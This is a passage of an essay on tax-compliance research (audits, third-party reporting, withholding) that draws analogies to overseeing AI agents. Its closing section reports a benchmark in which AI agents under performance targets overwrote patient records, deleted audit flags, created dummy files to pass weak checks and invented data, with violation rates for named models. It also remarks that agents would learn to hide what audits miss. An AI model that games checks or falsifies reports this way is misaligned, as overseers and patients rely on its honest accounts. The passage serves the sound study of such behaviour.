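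A narrow audit could produce a fall like this by showing the taxpayer what the IRS is not checking. Suppose the plumber deducts $3,000 for tools and leaves $20,000 of cash income off his return. The IRS writes to ask for the tool receipts, he sends them, and the IRS closes the case. He now knows that his return was audited and nobody asked about the missing $20,000. Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* reports a laboratory experiment in which audits that uncovered most of the undeclared income raised later compliance, while ineffective audits lowered it.

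That explanation does not fit all the field results. Late mail audits are just as narrow and impersonal as early ones, yet they raised reported tax. Beer and colleagues found that differences in the items early and late audits asked about did not explain the gap. The fall in reported tax after early audits came mainly from people who had reported no taxable income and people who earned more than $70,000. Beer and colleagues suspect a psychological cause but leave the question open. The IRS did not randomly assign audit types or timing, so some hidden difference between the groups could also be responsible.

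A randomised trial in Norway found more favourable results for audits by mail. Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues (2024) studied taxpayers who had claimed large deductions that no third party had reported. The tax authority audited some of them by mail and sent others only a letter encouraging them to reconsider their claims. Both groups claimed less that year and the year after. The audit cost about five times as much as the letter and reduced deductions by about five times as much, so the two were about equally cost-effective. In this trial, the audit examined the item that people were overclaiming, so they had little reason to conclude that nobody was checking it.

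The effect of audit depth therefore seems to depend mostly on what the taxpayer is hiding. A narrow audit can work as well as a broad one if it covers the hidden item, but if it misses that item it may be worse than no audit, at least when the taxpayer can see what the examiner checked. An AI agent in training would learn even more directly to hide what audits miss, because a report that hides a harm and passes an audit keeps its full score.

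### People the authority never audited

Audits may also affect people who only hear about them. Economists call this general deterrence, as opposed to the specific deterrence of the person audited. General deterrence is much harder to measure, because there is no unaffected control group when the whole country can hear about the audits.

Some studies avoid this problem by looking at small networks. *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns* (Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. Taxpayers become more compliant when the IRS audits or visits another client of their tax preparer. When a tax authority wrote to some households about their reporting, the neighbours of those households were more likely to stop evading than people in areas where nobody had received a letter. But each of these effects was found in one network, and nobody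 knows whether they add up across a country.

Plumley and his colleagues at the IRS and the research organisation MITRE tried to estimate the total. Their paper is a draft that the IRS marked as not for citation, and its figures are provisional. Budget cuts had halved the audit rate for individuals, from 1 percent in 2008 to 0.5 percent in 2014, but the change differed between groups. The rate fell by almost 80 percent for one group of well-paid employees and investors and rose by 12 percent for one group of small business owners. The researchers used these differences to check whether misreporting in the IRS's random audits had grown more where the audit rate had fallen more. They used audit rates from earlier years because they assumed that news of the rate takes time to reach people.

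They estimate that a dollar spent on audits brings in about $3 directly and another $5 to $20 from people the IRS did not audit. The older studies they cite vary as widely. For each dollar that audits collect directly, the estimates of indirect revenue are $2 for high earners and $6, $9 or $11 for taxpayers in general. Two other studies found mixed evidence of any effect.

I would put little weight on the top of that range.

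The IRS did not cut audits at random, so anything else that changed reporting in the same groups over those years, such as the recession, could distort the estimate unless the researchers controlled for it. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the experiment in Uruguay. Firms there barely reacted when the tax authority told them whether their chance of an audit was 25 or 50 percent, so it would be surprising if Americans reacted strongly to a change of half a percentage point that most of them never heard about. Tax preparers may explain the difference, because they follow audit rates for their work and can pass their caution on to hundreds of clients.

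There is stronger evidence on how much audits raise from the audited people themselves. According to the IRS's internal accounts, each dollar spent auditing returns filed from 2010 to 2014 initially raised $2.17 on average. The figure was $3.20 for people between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income and $6.30 for the top 0.1 percent, even though their audits cost more. Including the extra tax that audited people pay in later years, an additional dollar spent on people above the 90th percentile yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. So audits of the rich can be the best investment even if the rich respond less to them in percentage terms, because much more money is at stake.

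### Memory, beliefs and the next return

An audit changes a taxpayer's later behaviour only if the taxpayer remembers it. In Uruguay, firms audited in the past three years put the chance of another audit at 63.9 percent, while other firms put their chance of an audit at 38.1 percent. This is the reverse of the "bomb-crater effect" seen in some laboratory experiments, where people cheat more after an audit because they assume another won't follow so soon. Memories also fade, or newer experience replaces them, so a single audit or letter has less influence after several years without another.

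The taxpayer also has to learn something that makes hiding look less attractive, but this doesn't always require a fine. Norway's tax authority ran random audits of a single item on the tax return and imposed no penalties, yet people whose claims it corrected reported more accurately for six years. They had learned that the authority could find the error, and some may also have learned the rule for that item.

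Finally, the taxpayer has to deal with the same authority again, and the authority has to be able to use what it found. An audit that uncovers rent from a flat gives the IRS a figure to compare with next year's return, and a sudden drop would look odd. A plumber's cash income can halve from one year to the next for innocent reasons, so last year's audit is a poor guide to this year's income. This may be why Advani and colleagues found longer-lasting effects for stable kinds of income, and why the Americans with the most volatile incomes in DeBacker and colleagues' study soon went back to reporting as they had before.

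These conditions often don't hold for AI agents. A purchasing agent may start each order with no memory of earlier audits. An audit can then change its later reports only if the overseer retrains the model or adds the finding to its instructions. Unlike a tax audit, retraining changes every copy of the model, including those that nobody audited, even if news of the audit doesn't spread. The overseer can also keep the audited facts about each supplier and compare them with the next report, whichever copy of the agent writes it.

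## Field evidence on third-party reporting

In Denmark, Kleven and colleagues found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported. Results were more mixed in studies from five other countries, which examined what happened when third-party records became available, when tax authorities began to use them, or when the people supplying them had a reason to lie.

### How a second record deters evasion

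Suppose a bakery buys $1,000 of flour from a mill. The mill records a sale and the bakery records a purchase. If the mill leaves the sale off its tax return, the bakery still has a record that the mill can't change. Software can compare the two figures, and from any difference the authority can see which firm to question, about which item, and roughly how much money is involved. Without the bakery's record, an examiner would have to reconstruct the mill's sales from bank deposits or grain deliveries. As with wages, the authority can make the comparison every time, so a mill that expects it declares the sale.

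This check can fail if the bakery never recorded the purchase, if nobody compares the two records, or if nobody acts on the difference. The firms could also agree on a false figure, but under VAT they usually have little reason to, because a firm owes VAT on its sales and deducts the VAT on its purchases. At Chile's rate of 19 percent, the mill owes $190 on the flour and the bakery deducts $190. If both keep the sale off their books, the mill saves $190 and the bakery loses $190, so together they gain nothing.

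Concealment can spread from a shop back to its suppliers. A family that buys bread deducts nothing, so it has no reason to ask for a receipt. If the bakery hides $3,000 of bread sales, it saves $570 in tax. It may then want to hide its flour purchases too, because a bakery that buys a lot of flour and sells little bread looks suspicious. Giving up the $190 deduction for the flour still leaves the bakery $380 ahead, and the mill is willing to sell without a receipt.

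### Audit threats and the paper trail in Chile

Most Chilean firms kept their records in handwritten books, which the tax authority could see only during an audit. In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) worked with the authority to test whether these records deterred evasion anyway.

Chile's tax authority wrote to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms in two waves, starting in December 2008. It told each firm that it had been selected for analysis and might be audited if irregularities were found. Another 306,600 firms received no letter. After the first wave, the median VAT payment rose by about 12 percent, and the effect faded over about 15 months. Letters about the authority's website or Chile's good record of paying taxes had no comparable effect, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than simply receiving a letter.

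Pomeranz then compared different entries on the same firms' returns, using 133,156 firms that sold both to consumers and to other businesses.

| Entry on the VAT return | Change in the share of firms declaring more than a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Sales to consumers | +1.33 percentage points |
| Sales to other firms | +0.12 points |
| Purchases | +0.16 points |

Only the first change is statistically significant. The smaller effect on sales to other firms suggests that firms were already declaring most of those sales, not that audit threats work best where there are no records. An audit uncovers a hidden sale more easily if the buyer has recorded it, so if firms had been hiding both kinds of sale equally, the letter should have had more effect on sales to other firms. This inference is indirect, since the letter might have made firms think of their shop sales in particular, although Pomeranz's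 interviews with firms gave no sign of this.

A second experiment tested whether the effect spread from firm to firm. The authority chose 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms whose returns looked suspicious, many because they reported buying more than they sold month after month but stayed in business. It warned a random half of them six months or more before a planned audit, then set out to audit them all. Because of delays and an earthquake, it audited only about 27 percent of the firms, with roughly equal shares in the warned and unwarned groups. During the audits, examiners recorded the trading partners each firm had before the warnings went out.

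Suppliers of the warned firms became 4.3 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, but the warned firms' business customers did not change what they declared. This pattern fits the incentives of the VAT better than a general fear of audits, which should have affected the customers too. A firm that expects an audit asks its suppliers for receipts, and the suppliers then have to declare the sales. Its customers lose nothing when it starts to issue receipts, because they can deduct more.

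All these firms were already subject to VAT before the experiment, but the paper trail had evidently not stopped them from evading tax. Pomeranz therefore calls the common term "self-enforcement" misleading. The small rural firms were probably right to think that nobody would check their books, and the records deterred evasion only once an audit was likely.

### Rewarding customers in São Paulo

The Brazilian state of São Paulo tried to give shoppers an incentive to ask for receipts, as business buyers already had. From October 2007, it phased in a programme that refunded part of the tax the shop had paid to customers who gave their taxpayer number at the till. The refund averaged about 1 percent of the purchase price. The state later added a lottery ticket for every $50 spent. Customers could look up their receipts online and complain if one was missing or showed too low a price.

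Shops also had to start sending the authority every receipt instead of only monthly totals. Naritomi argues in *Consumers as Tax Auditors* that this requirement alone should have changed little, because a shop could simply send the receipts for the sales it was already declaring. Customers knew what they had paid and could see what the shop had reported, so they provided an independent check that more detailed data from the taxpayer could not.

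Naritomi compared retailers with wholesalers, who sell mainly to other firms. The two groups' reported revenue had moved closely together before the programme. The programme raised retailers' reported revenue by an estimated 21 percent over its first four years. Because it was not assigned at random, any other change that favoured retailers after 2007 could distort this figure. Some customers also asked wholesalers for receipts, which biases the estimate downward.

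The state's tax revenue rose by 9.3 percent, net of the rewards it paid. Part of the rewards' cost was unavoidable, because the state could not tell which sales a shop would have declared anyway and so had to reward customers for those too.

The lottery seems to have been a cheap way to keep people interested. Customers who won as little as $5 asked for more receipts over the next six months than non-winners who had the same chance of winning. Their recorded spending rose by about $16, more than the prize. A shop that wants a customer to skip the receipt can offer a discount equal to the rebate, but the appeal of a lottery ticket is harder to match.

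### Displacement to unreported costs

A tax on profit depends on revenue and costs. If third parties report only revenue, a firm can admit to more revenue and claim more costs. This seems to have happened in Ecuador, where *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied the first large-scale use of third-party records.

Ecuador's tax authority had been collecting digital records of firms' purchases since 2007. It could calculate a third-party total of a firm's revenue by adding what customers reported buying from the firm to its card sales, exports and bank interest. Until 2011 it did this only in special cases, and the records had little effect. In 24 percent of company tax returns for 2009 and 2010, reported revenue was below the third-party total, even though that total was incomplete.

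In 2011 and 2012, the authority emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms whose returns for 2008 to 2010 showed a gap, and asked them to file corrected returns. Only 11 to 19 percent did so, depending on the year of the return. Some notices never arrived, but most firms appear to have ignored them. They ran little risk, because the law allowed prosecution only if an official had delivered the notice in person, and the authority couldn't afford to deliver them that way.

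In its notices about 2009 and 2010, the authority stated how much revenue it had found. More than a third of the firms that filed a correction changed their revenue to exactly that amount. Among firms that reported more revenue, the increase averaged 93 cents for each dollar of the gap between what they had first reported and what the authority had found. The notices about 2008 included no figure, and firms added only 36 cents per dollar. They apparently guessed at how much the authority knew and admitted to less.

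Firms added 96 cents of costs for every dollar of revenue they added. Suppose a company had reported revenue of $200,000 and costs of $190,000, and the notice put its revenue at $300,000. At the average rates, it would report revenue of $293,000 and costs of about $279,300. Its taxable profit would rise from $10,000 to about $13,700. If it had corrected its revenue to $300,000 and left its costs unchanged, its profit would have risen to $110,000.

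The added costs might be genuine. Firms in Ecuador told the researchers that they watched their reported profit rate, because a low rate attracts audits. A firm that hides sales may therefore also hide some real costs, to look like a smaller business with a normal profit. Carrillo and colleagues found direct signs of this in the 5 percent of returns showing tax due that reported lower costs than third parties did. But they doubt that honest corrections explain most of the offset. More than a quarter of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue at all, which is hard to do by accident. The added costs closely matched the added revenue even when the amounts reached hundreds of thousands of dollars, and firms most often changed the entry for "Other Administrative Costs", which is difficult to verify.

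If every firm notified about 2009 and 2010 had accepted the authority's figure and changed nothing else, Ecuador would have collected $193 million. The firms that filed corrections accounted for about $23 million of this. All three rounds of notices together brought in about $2 million. Ecuador therefore lost far more money by not pursuing firms that ignored the notices than it lost to displacement, although displacement eliminated most of what remained.

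The same offset appeared in the United States, where the IRS has much stronger powers. Since 2011, card companies and payment services such as PayPal have reported the payments they process for businesses on Form 1099-K. *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017) examined the tax returns of all American sole proprietors from 2004 to 2012 and found that the reporting had a small overall effect.

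One reason is that card companies can report only card sales, while businesses that evade tax usually do so on cash sales. The larger the share of sales a business takes in cash, the less of its income the reports cover. A restaurant with $300,000 in card sales and $100,000 in cash sales can declare $320,000 without contradicting the card companies' reports.

The researchers therefore concentrated on businesses whose declared receipts were within 5 percent of the amount on the form, about a tenth of the businesses that received the form. Some of these sell only online, so they have no other receipts. Others probably declared only what the IRS could already see. In this group, up to 30 percent filed a business return for the first time because of the form. Those that had filed before raised their reported receipts by up to 24 percent and their expenses by up to 13 percent, mostly under "Other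 Expenses". These percentages have different bases, so they can't be compared directly, but Slemrod and colleagues judge that the added expenses largely offset the added receipts.

Retailers in São Paulo also reported higher expenses, but these offset only part of the increase in their reported sales. Naritomi suggests that the VAT limited the offset, because a purchase that one firm deducts has to appear as another firm's taxable sale. In Ecuador, a consulting fee reported under "Other Administrative Costs" often had no such counterpart in the tax authority's records. The countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with evasion moving to whichever figure has no second record.

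### Collusion between employers and workers

Employers and workers have less reason to contradict each other than a mill and a bakery do. Suppose a worker earns $100 and pays 30 percent income tax. The employer pays a 14 percent payroll tax on the wage, and a 25 percent tax on profit after deducting the wage and the payroll tax. If the employer pays in cash and neither reports it, the worker saves $30. The employer saves $14 in payroll tax but loses deductions worth $28.50, a net loss of $14.50. Together they gain $15.50, so the worker could compensate the employer and both would be better off.

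If the employer pays the $100 out of undeclared sales, it avoids another $25 in profit tax, and the joint gain for employer and worker rises to $40.50. Undeclared wages are therefore most attractive in businesses that also have undeclared sales, such as restaurants and building firms that take cash.

*Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees* (Bjørneby, Alstadsæter and Telle, 2018) used a randomised field experiment in Norway to study agreements between employers and workers to under-report pay. Audits of employers found pay that the employers had left out of their reports to the tax authority. Matching the workers' returns against those reports could not have revealed it, because both gave the same false figure.

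### Why large firms find collusion harder

Kleven, Kreiner and Saez built a model of why such agreements break down as firms grow. A large firm needs accurate records of its sales and wages because managers, accountants and other staff rely on them. Anyone who sees these records can give the authority proof of evasion, and an employee might do so after a quarrel or dismissal, out of conscience, or for a reward. The evasion stays hidden only if everyone with access to the records stays silent.

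If each employee has a 1 percent chance of informing the authority in a given year, a firm with 5 employees faces a 5 percent risk of exposure. With 500 employees, the risk is over 99 percent. Under the American fraud penalty of 75 percent, evasion loses money on average once the probability of detection exceeds 57 percent, which in this example happens at 85 employees. The firm could show the true figures to only a few trusted managers, but everyone else would then have to work with false ones.

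The calculation assumes that employees decide independently. In a family business they may not, and workers who took untaxed wages may stay silent because they would have to pay the tax. In such cases, the number of employees overstates the number of possible informants.

In Chile, smaller firms reacted more strongly to the audit letters, as the model predicts if they had been evading more. But smaller firms also make a larger share of their sales to consumers. When Pomeranz took this into account, the gap between small and large firms shrank by about 40 percent on one measure and two thirds on another. Missing receipts may therefore explain much of the apparent effect of firm size, and the Chilean evidence for the informant part of the model is weak.

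Naritomi adapts the model to shops and their customers. A shop that wants to keep hiding sales has to offer each customer a discount worth at least as much as the state's reward. It also has to go to the trouble of making a deal over every sale, and each deal reveals the evasion to one more person. If *d* is the detection rate of an ordinary audit, *N* the number of customers and *ε* the chance that any one of them informs the authority, the detection rate becomes

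1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *ε*)^*N*

Suppose ordinary audits find 20 percent of hidden sales and one customer in 1,000 would inform. The detection rate then rises to only 23 percent for a plumber with 40 customers, but to 89 percent for a café with 2,000. The plumber also needs to make only 40 deals with customers to hide sales, each over a large bill. Rewards for receipts should therefore work well for cafés and badly for plumbers. In São Paulo, reported revenue did increase more in sectors with many customers and many small sales.

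### Evidence on paid informants

In São Paulo, customers had filed 1.15 million complaints about some 134,000 establishments by the end of 2011. Only about 135,000 people filed them, roughly one in 300 of those who had asked for receipts. Firms reported 7 percent more receipts and 3 percent more revenue after a customer first complained about them. Customers chose when to complain, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the timing fits with firms having underestimated the risk until a customer reported them.

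A customer could file a first complaint without proof. The shop then had ten days to respond, and if the customer was still dissatisfied, they could file an official complaint with a photograph of the receipt or other evidence. If this led to a fine, the customer received part of it. Any reward for accusations risks encouraging false ones, and paying only for complaints that hold up reduces that risk.

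It is unclear how much the payments themselves contributed, because customers got rebates, lottery tickets and the complaints system within about a year of each other, and the data do not show which complaints led to a fine. Dyck and colleagues, whom Naritomi cites, found that both money and access to information encourage people to report corporate fraud in the United States. Rewarding someone who never sees the true figures would therefore achieve little.

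### Conditions for a useful second record

Each of the five programmes lacked something at some point, and the gaps suggest different remedies.

| What the second record needs | Where it was missing | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A source that does not gain from the same lie | Undeclared wages in Norway | Audit employers, or reward workers who report them |
| Coverage of both sides of the account | Costs in Ecuador and the United States | Allow only costs that the seller confirms |
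| Someone who compares the records and acts | Rural firms in Chile, ignored notices in Ecuador | Announce audits and penalise firms that do not respond |
| Collusion that costs more than it saves | Shop sales in São Paulo before 2007 | Give customers a reason to ask for receipts |

Meeting three of these conditions may achieve little if the fourth fails. Carrillo and colleagues similarly write that the weakest link may matter most in tax collection. Ecuador had independent records, and many firms corrected their revenue to the dollar, but they also reported higher costs, which were not checked, so the tax they owed barely changed.

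The remedies also have drawbacks. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that a government might refuse deductions that are hard to verify, but honest firms would then lose deductions for real expenses whenever the seller keeps poor records. A tax on revenue instead of profit would remove the reason to inflate costs, but a wholesaler that makes 2 cents of profit on each dollar of sales would pay the same tax on that dollar as a law firm that makes 40.

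It can be hard to tell from the reports alone whether a remedy works, because successful matching and displacement both produce returns that agree with the third-party figure. The model by Hämäläinen and colleagues provides one test for information that firms use to qualify for lenient treatment, such as the category of an expense or the size of the business. If the authority verifies this information well enough, reports should not cluster at advantageous values. A cluster just below a size limit, for example, would suggest that firms are adjusting their figures to stay under it.

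Once a tax authority can match sales records between firms, its audits are most useful for checking the sales and costs that nobody else reports. Pomeranz sees a case for more audits of firms that sell to consumers, because a shop that expects an audit declares more of its own sales and demands receipts from its suppliers, which then have to declare more too. These audits are expensive, however, because the shops are small and their customers keep no records that an examiner could check.

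## Field evidence on withholding

With a third-party report, a tax authority knows what someone owes, but the taxpayer still has the money. Boning notes in *Does Employer Withholding Affect Tax Compliance, and Why?* that 14 million American taxpayers owed $138 billion in unpaid tax, penalties and interest that the IRS already knew about. Under withholding, the authority already has the money, and a taxpayer who wants any of it back has to file a return and justify the claim. Because employers both report wages and withhold tax from them, the near-perfect reporting of wages doesn't show how much each contributes.

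### Why it matters who pays first

Slemrod (2008) argues in *Does It Matter Who Writes the Check to the Government?* that, contrary to standard economic theory, it matters in every real tax system whether the buyer or the seller sends a tax to the government. His reasons are that people evade and that some parties are cheaper to supervise than others. For example, compliance with the American diesel tax improved when states moved the duty to pay it from retailers up to their suppliers.

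The theory gives a similar result for withholding. Suppose a café owes $1,300 in sales tax for the month but plans to declare only $500, and the company that processes its card payments withholds $300.

| What the café does | Total paid without withholding | Total paid with $300 withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Declares $500 and claims credit for the withheld tax | $500 | $500 |
| Declares $200 and gets a refund | $200 | $200 |
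| Files no return | $0 | $300 |
| Declares $500 and forgets the credit | $500 | $800 |

In the first two rows, withholding changes nothing. Brockmeyer and Hernandez (2022), in *Taxation, Information and Withholding*, show that this holds generally in the Allingham–Sandmo model if taxpayers reclaim withheld tax in full and don't change their view of enforcement. In the last two rows, the taxpayer does nothing, and withholding shifts the resulting loss from the authority to the taxpayer. Withholding credit from an AI agent would shift the loss from inaction to the agent in the same way. Even in the second row, the café has to ask for its money back, which gives the authority a reason to look at its return.

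Withholding also takes the tax before the taxpayer can spend or hide the money, and it leaves the authority fewer parties to supervise. The companies and other bodies that deduct the tax are called withholding agents, and in Costa Rica in 2010, fewer than 150 of them collected from more than 14,000 firms. Withholding brings in some money even when the authority's records are poor. Almunia and colleagues, whom VoxDev cites, found that Ugandan buyers and sellers reported different amounts for 79 percent of their transactions, so an authority relying on those reports would have to settle many disagreements before it could collect.

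Taxpayers subject to withholding also learn that the authority has a record of their income, because the withholding agent has to tell them how much it took. The amount still due at filing may affect honesty too. *Paying Taxes Automatically* (Boning, 2018) cites research by Engström and colleagues in which even a small balance due led people to claim a dubious deduction.

### American states that adopted withholding

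The US government began withholding income tax from wages in 1943. States with their own income taxes followed between 1948 (Oregon) and 1987 (North Dakota). Bagchi and Dušek (2021), in *Third-party Reporting and Tax Collections*, used these dates to estimate how much withholding increased income tax revenue at unchanged tax rates. They found an immediate and permanent increase of about 22 percent. The published version, *The effects of introducing withholding and third-party reporting on tax collections* (2021), reports 29 percent. Dušek (2006), in *Are efficient taxes responsible for big government?*, had estimated 24 percent.

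Some of the extra revenue came from the timing of collection, not from greater honesty. In the year a state switched to withholding, it collected the previous year's tax from returns and the current year's from paychecks. That gain was temporary, but Dušek also identifies a small lasting one. When incomes rise and higher incomes face higher rates, a state that collects tax a year earlier also benefits from the growth a year earlier.

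States also chose when to adopt withholding. Dušek found that revenue from their other taxes rose by 3.8 percent at the same time, which he takes as a sign that states adopted withholding when they wanted more money. A state that wanted more money might also have audited more. Bagchi and Dušek looked for increased enforcement and for changes in the tax base, and found no support for either explanation. They found some evidence that far fewer people failed to file, as one would expect if the default had reversed.

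These estimates cannot separate the effects of withholding from those of reporting, because states introduced the two together, as *Do Taxes Increase Economic Inequality?* describes. A worker who had never filed became visible to the state in the same year that withholding began.

Later reforms also combined withholding with other changes. In 2012, Pennsylvania required employers to withhold local income tax from all employees. *The Effects of Introducing Withholding on Tax Compliance* (Bagchi, 2025) found that collections rose by about 9 percent, but the same law also merged local tax collectors into one per county. The increase was larger where fewer residents had been subject to withholding before, so withholding probably explains part of it. In Argentina, Garriga found that firms reported more sales after the government made their large trading partners withhold tax, but that reform also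 gave the government new reports.

### Changing withholding but not the reports

A 2011 reform in Costa Rica provides a cleaner test. Card companies already reported every card sale to the tax authority. They also withheld up to 6 percent of each sale as an advance on the firm's sales tax, which worked like a VAT and had a standard rate of 13 percent. In August 2011, the government changed the formula for each firm's withholding rate, and the average rate roughly doubled. The sales tax and the reporting stayed the same. Firms could not manipulate their new rates because the government calculated them from returns for the second half of 2010.

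Brockmeyer and Hernandez compared firms whose withholding rate rose in a reform to firms whose rate stayed the same. Before the reform, the two groups' tax payments moved together, including a peak every December. Afterwards, payments by firms whose rate had risen grew 32 percent relative to the other group, and the country's total sales tax revenue increased about 8 percent.

About half of the 32 percent was withheld tax that firms never claimed back. Claiming it meant filling in one extra box on the monthly return, yet before the reform fewer than half of the firms with withheld tax claimed any of it in a given month. After the reform, the unclaimed share of withheld tax rose from 27 to 38 percent. At those rates, doubling the tax withheld from $100 to $200 raises the unclaimed amount from $27 to $76. Brockmeyer and Hernandez suggest that keeping track of the deductions has a fixed cost,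 so firms claim only when the credit is large enough. Consistent with this, firms with more tax withheld claimed more often.

This half of the effect raises revenue but doesn't necessarily reduce evasion. A firm that hides half its sales pays closer to what it owes if it doesn't claim the credit, but an honest firm that forgets the credit pays too much.

The other half came from firms declaring more tax. The amount they declared, before any credit for withholding, rose by 21 percent, entirely because they claimed less for tax paid on purchases. In Ecuador, by contrast, firms reported higher costs when the tax authority confronted them with their revenue.

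Brockmeyer and Hernandez think that withholding made firms expect more enforcement. Each month, the card company sent firms a statement of the sales it had processed and the tax it had withheld. Declared tax rose most among firms new to withholding, firms that reclaimed the withheld tax and so must have read the statement, and firms that had previously underreported. Firms outside all three groups did not declare more. Audit rates did not change. The researchers did not directly measure what firms believed, but two other reforms gave similar results. When routine updates moved firms from a zero to a positive withholding rate, their declared tax rose by 12 percent. In 2015, card companies also began to withhold income tax, and declared income tax rose by 25 percent among firms that had earlier reported less revenue than third parties reported for them.

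The Costa Rican reform therefore does not fully separate the effect of withholding from that of reporting. It gave the tax authority no new information, but it may have made many firms notice for the first time how much the authority already knew. A clear letter listing each firm's reported card sales might have had some of the same effect.

Boning studied a cut in withholding in the United States under the 2009 economic stimulus, during which employers continued to report wages. Two groups of wage earners received the same increase in after-tax income, but one group got $250 of it too early and so had a smaller refund or a larger bill at filing. This led an additional 1.4 percent of taxpayers to pay late. For each dollar that employers no longer withheld, about 5 cents was still unpaid at the deadline, or 20 cents among people who owed a balance.

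Boning concludes that hassle and procrastination explain the late payments better than a lack of money, which could make paying late a rational choice. Taxpayers who earned interest, and so probably had savings, reacted just as strongly as others, although paying late cost about 9 percent a year and savings earned much less. Late payers also made more errors on their returns, including errors that raised their own tax. If Boning is right, withholding also helps many taxpayers.

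Five cents on the dollar is a small effect compared with Costa Rica's. The IRS can deduct an unpaid bill from later refunds, so most people who missed the deadline eventually paid. In Costa Rica, about half of firms failed to file at all, despite extensive third-party reporting. Withholding probably helps most where an authority has good information but is bad at acting on it.

### Tax on inputs in Pakistan

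VAT includes a form of withholding, because a firm pays tax on its purchases before it can deduct that tax on its return. Waseem (2019), in *Information, Asymmetric Incentives, or Withholding?*, used Pakistan's gradual introduction of VAT to separate withholding from the other mechanisms. Withholding puts pressure on the buyer, who has already paid the tax, while a buyer's demand for receipts puts pressure on the seller, as in Chile. Matching the two firms' records could affect either firm.

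In *The Role of Withholding in the Self-Enforcement of a Value-Added Tax*, Waseem (2022) compared manufacturers already subject to VAT with importers, which use little energy. In July 1998, Pakistan extended the tax to the wholesalers, distributors and retailers that manufacturers sold to, and manufacturers' reported sales did not change significantly. In July 1999, it extended the tax to energy suppliers, and manufacturers' reported sales rose by an estimated 40 log points or more, or roughly 50 percent.

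Suppose a textile mill sells $200,000 of cloth, buys $60,000 of taxed materials and uses $40,000 of untaxed electricity. It declares sales of only $65,000, so at a 15 percent rate it pays $750. Once electricity is taxable, the mill pays the power company another $6,000 in tax. If it still declared $65,000, its deductions would exceed the tax on its sales by $5,250. Few firms except exporters regularly report a negative balance, so this would probably attract an audit. To pay the same $750 as before, the mill has to declare $105,000. The government now receives $6,750 from the mill and the power company. If the mill were honest, the two would pay $21,000 both before and after the change.

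Firms clustered just above a balance of zero. New records from energy suppliers probably don't explain the jump, because the tax authority could not yet match invoices electronically. The comparison between 1998 and 1999 is weaker evidence against the other mechanisms, because the earlier extension brought only about a tenth as much trade into the tax as the later one.

Withholding still depended on inspectors. The mill declares more only because it might be audited. As VAT spread, more manufacturers registered for it, but the new registrants did not file returns or pay until inspectors began visiting them in 2000.

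### Costs and abuses

A withholding agent sees only the payment, so it often takes the wrong amount. Suppose a Costa Rican shop buys goods for $80,000 and sells them for $100,000, all by card. It owes $2,600 in sales tax, but at a 6 percent rate the card company withholds $6,000. The shop is $3,400 short of cash even if it has been honest. The 2011 reform raised rates for firms like this one, with low margins and mostly domestic sales. A firm that had reported no liability for three months in a row could request a refund, but the request could take several months and often led to an audit. Most firms owed more than the card companies withheld, so they did not need to request one.

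Brockmeyer and Hernandez found little evidence that the reform reduced firms' employment or wage bills. Firms also moved few of their sales from cards to cash, with the share of card sales falling by about one percentage point in the average firm. The researchers calculate that Costa Rica's maximum withholding rate was probably too low. However, they assume that firms reclaim all the withheld tax they are owed, while firms in their data left more than a third of it unclaimed. Allowing for honest firms that overpay would weaken the case for a higher rate.

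American employees also tend to pay too much in advance. Default withholding assumes that they are single and have no allowances, so it exceeds what most of them owe, and the IRS pays no interest on the excess it refunds. Employees can change the amount but are slow to do so. Jones found in *Inertia and Overwithholding* that people offset less than 30 percent of a change in their expected refund within a year, and about half within three years. Some may not want to change it. Barr and Dokko (2008) surveyed about 1,000 households for *Paying to Save* and found that low- and moderate-income taxpayers preferred over-withholding.

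Refunds create a new opportunity for fraud, because a false claim can extract money that nobody ever paid in, whereas hiding income saves at most the tax due on it. Waseem (2019), in *Overclaimed Refunds, Undeclared Sales, and Invoice Mills*, studied five Pakistani industries whose VAT rate the government cut from 15 percent to zero, and estimated that they had been overclaiming refunds by about 22 percent. "Invoice mills", which do no real business, can supply the paperwork for false claims. Checking every refund closely would stop more fraud but would delay payment to honest firms.

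Withholding agents may also keep the tax. An employer in financial trouble may pay suppliers with the workers' tax it holds in its own bank account. Most American employers send the money on, and the executives responsible can be personally liable for whatever is missing. Boning and his co-authors found that contact from enforcement officers greatly increased payments by the few employers that seemed uncooperative. Costa Rica limited the temptation by making card companies hand over the tax the day after each sale.

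## Observed conduct of scored AI agents

Withholding and matching make it hard for wage earners to hide income, but many AI agents still report on their own work, much as a self-employed plumber reports his own income. Two sets of tests and one large break-in provide evidence of how agents behave under pressure to score well or finish a task. Nobody varied the chance of an audit in any of them.

### Rule-breaking under performance targets

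The clinical trial scenario, in which an agent overwrote 25 patient records, comes from ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios by Li and colleagues. Each scenario gives an agent a job, some rules, a performance indicator and a computer whose files it can change. Some scenarios deliberately include a weak check, such as a script that confirms that a safety log exists but not that its contents are genuine.

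Li and colleagues ran 12 models through two versions of every scenario. The user told the agent to make sure it reached the target in one version, and only mentioned what a good result would bring in the other. A panel of AI models rated the severity of each run, and the researchers counted a run as a violation if the median rating indicated intentional misconduct. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, though this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9 percent of scenarios. The violation rate was 21 percent for GPT-5.5, 44 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63 percent for Grok 4.20. Nine of the 12 models had violations in at least a quarter of their runs.

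The explicit order made little difference to the violation rate, which averaged about 33 percent across the 12 models with the order and 29 percent without it. Newer models were not reliably better than their predecessors. The rate rose in four product families and fell in five.

These rates measure how often agents committed misconduct, not whether they disclosed it, but many of the violations were falsifications. Agents deleted audit flags, created dummy files to pass a check, invented patient data and overwrote the statistics of failed experiments, so comparing their reports with the files would reveal little.

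### What agents reported after breaking a rule

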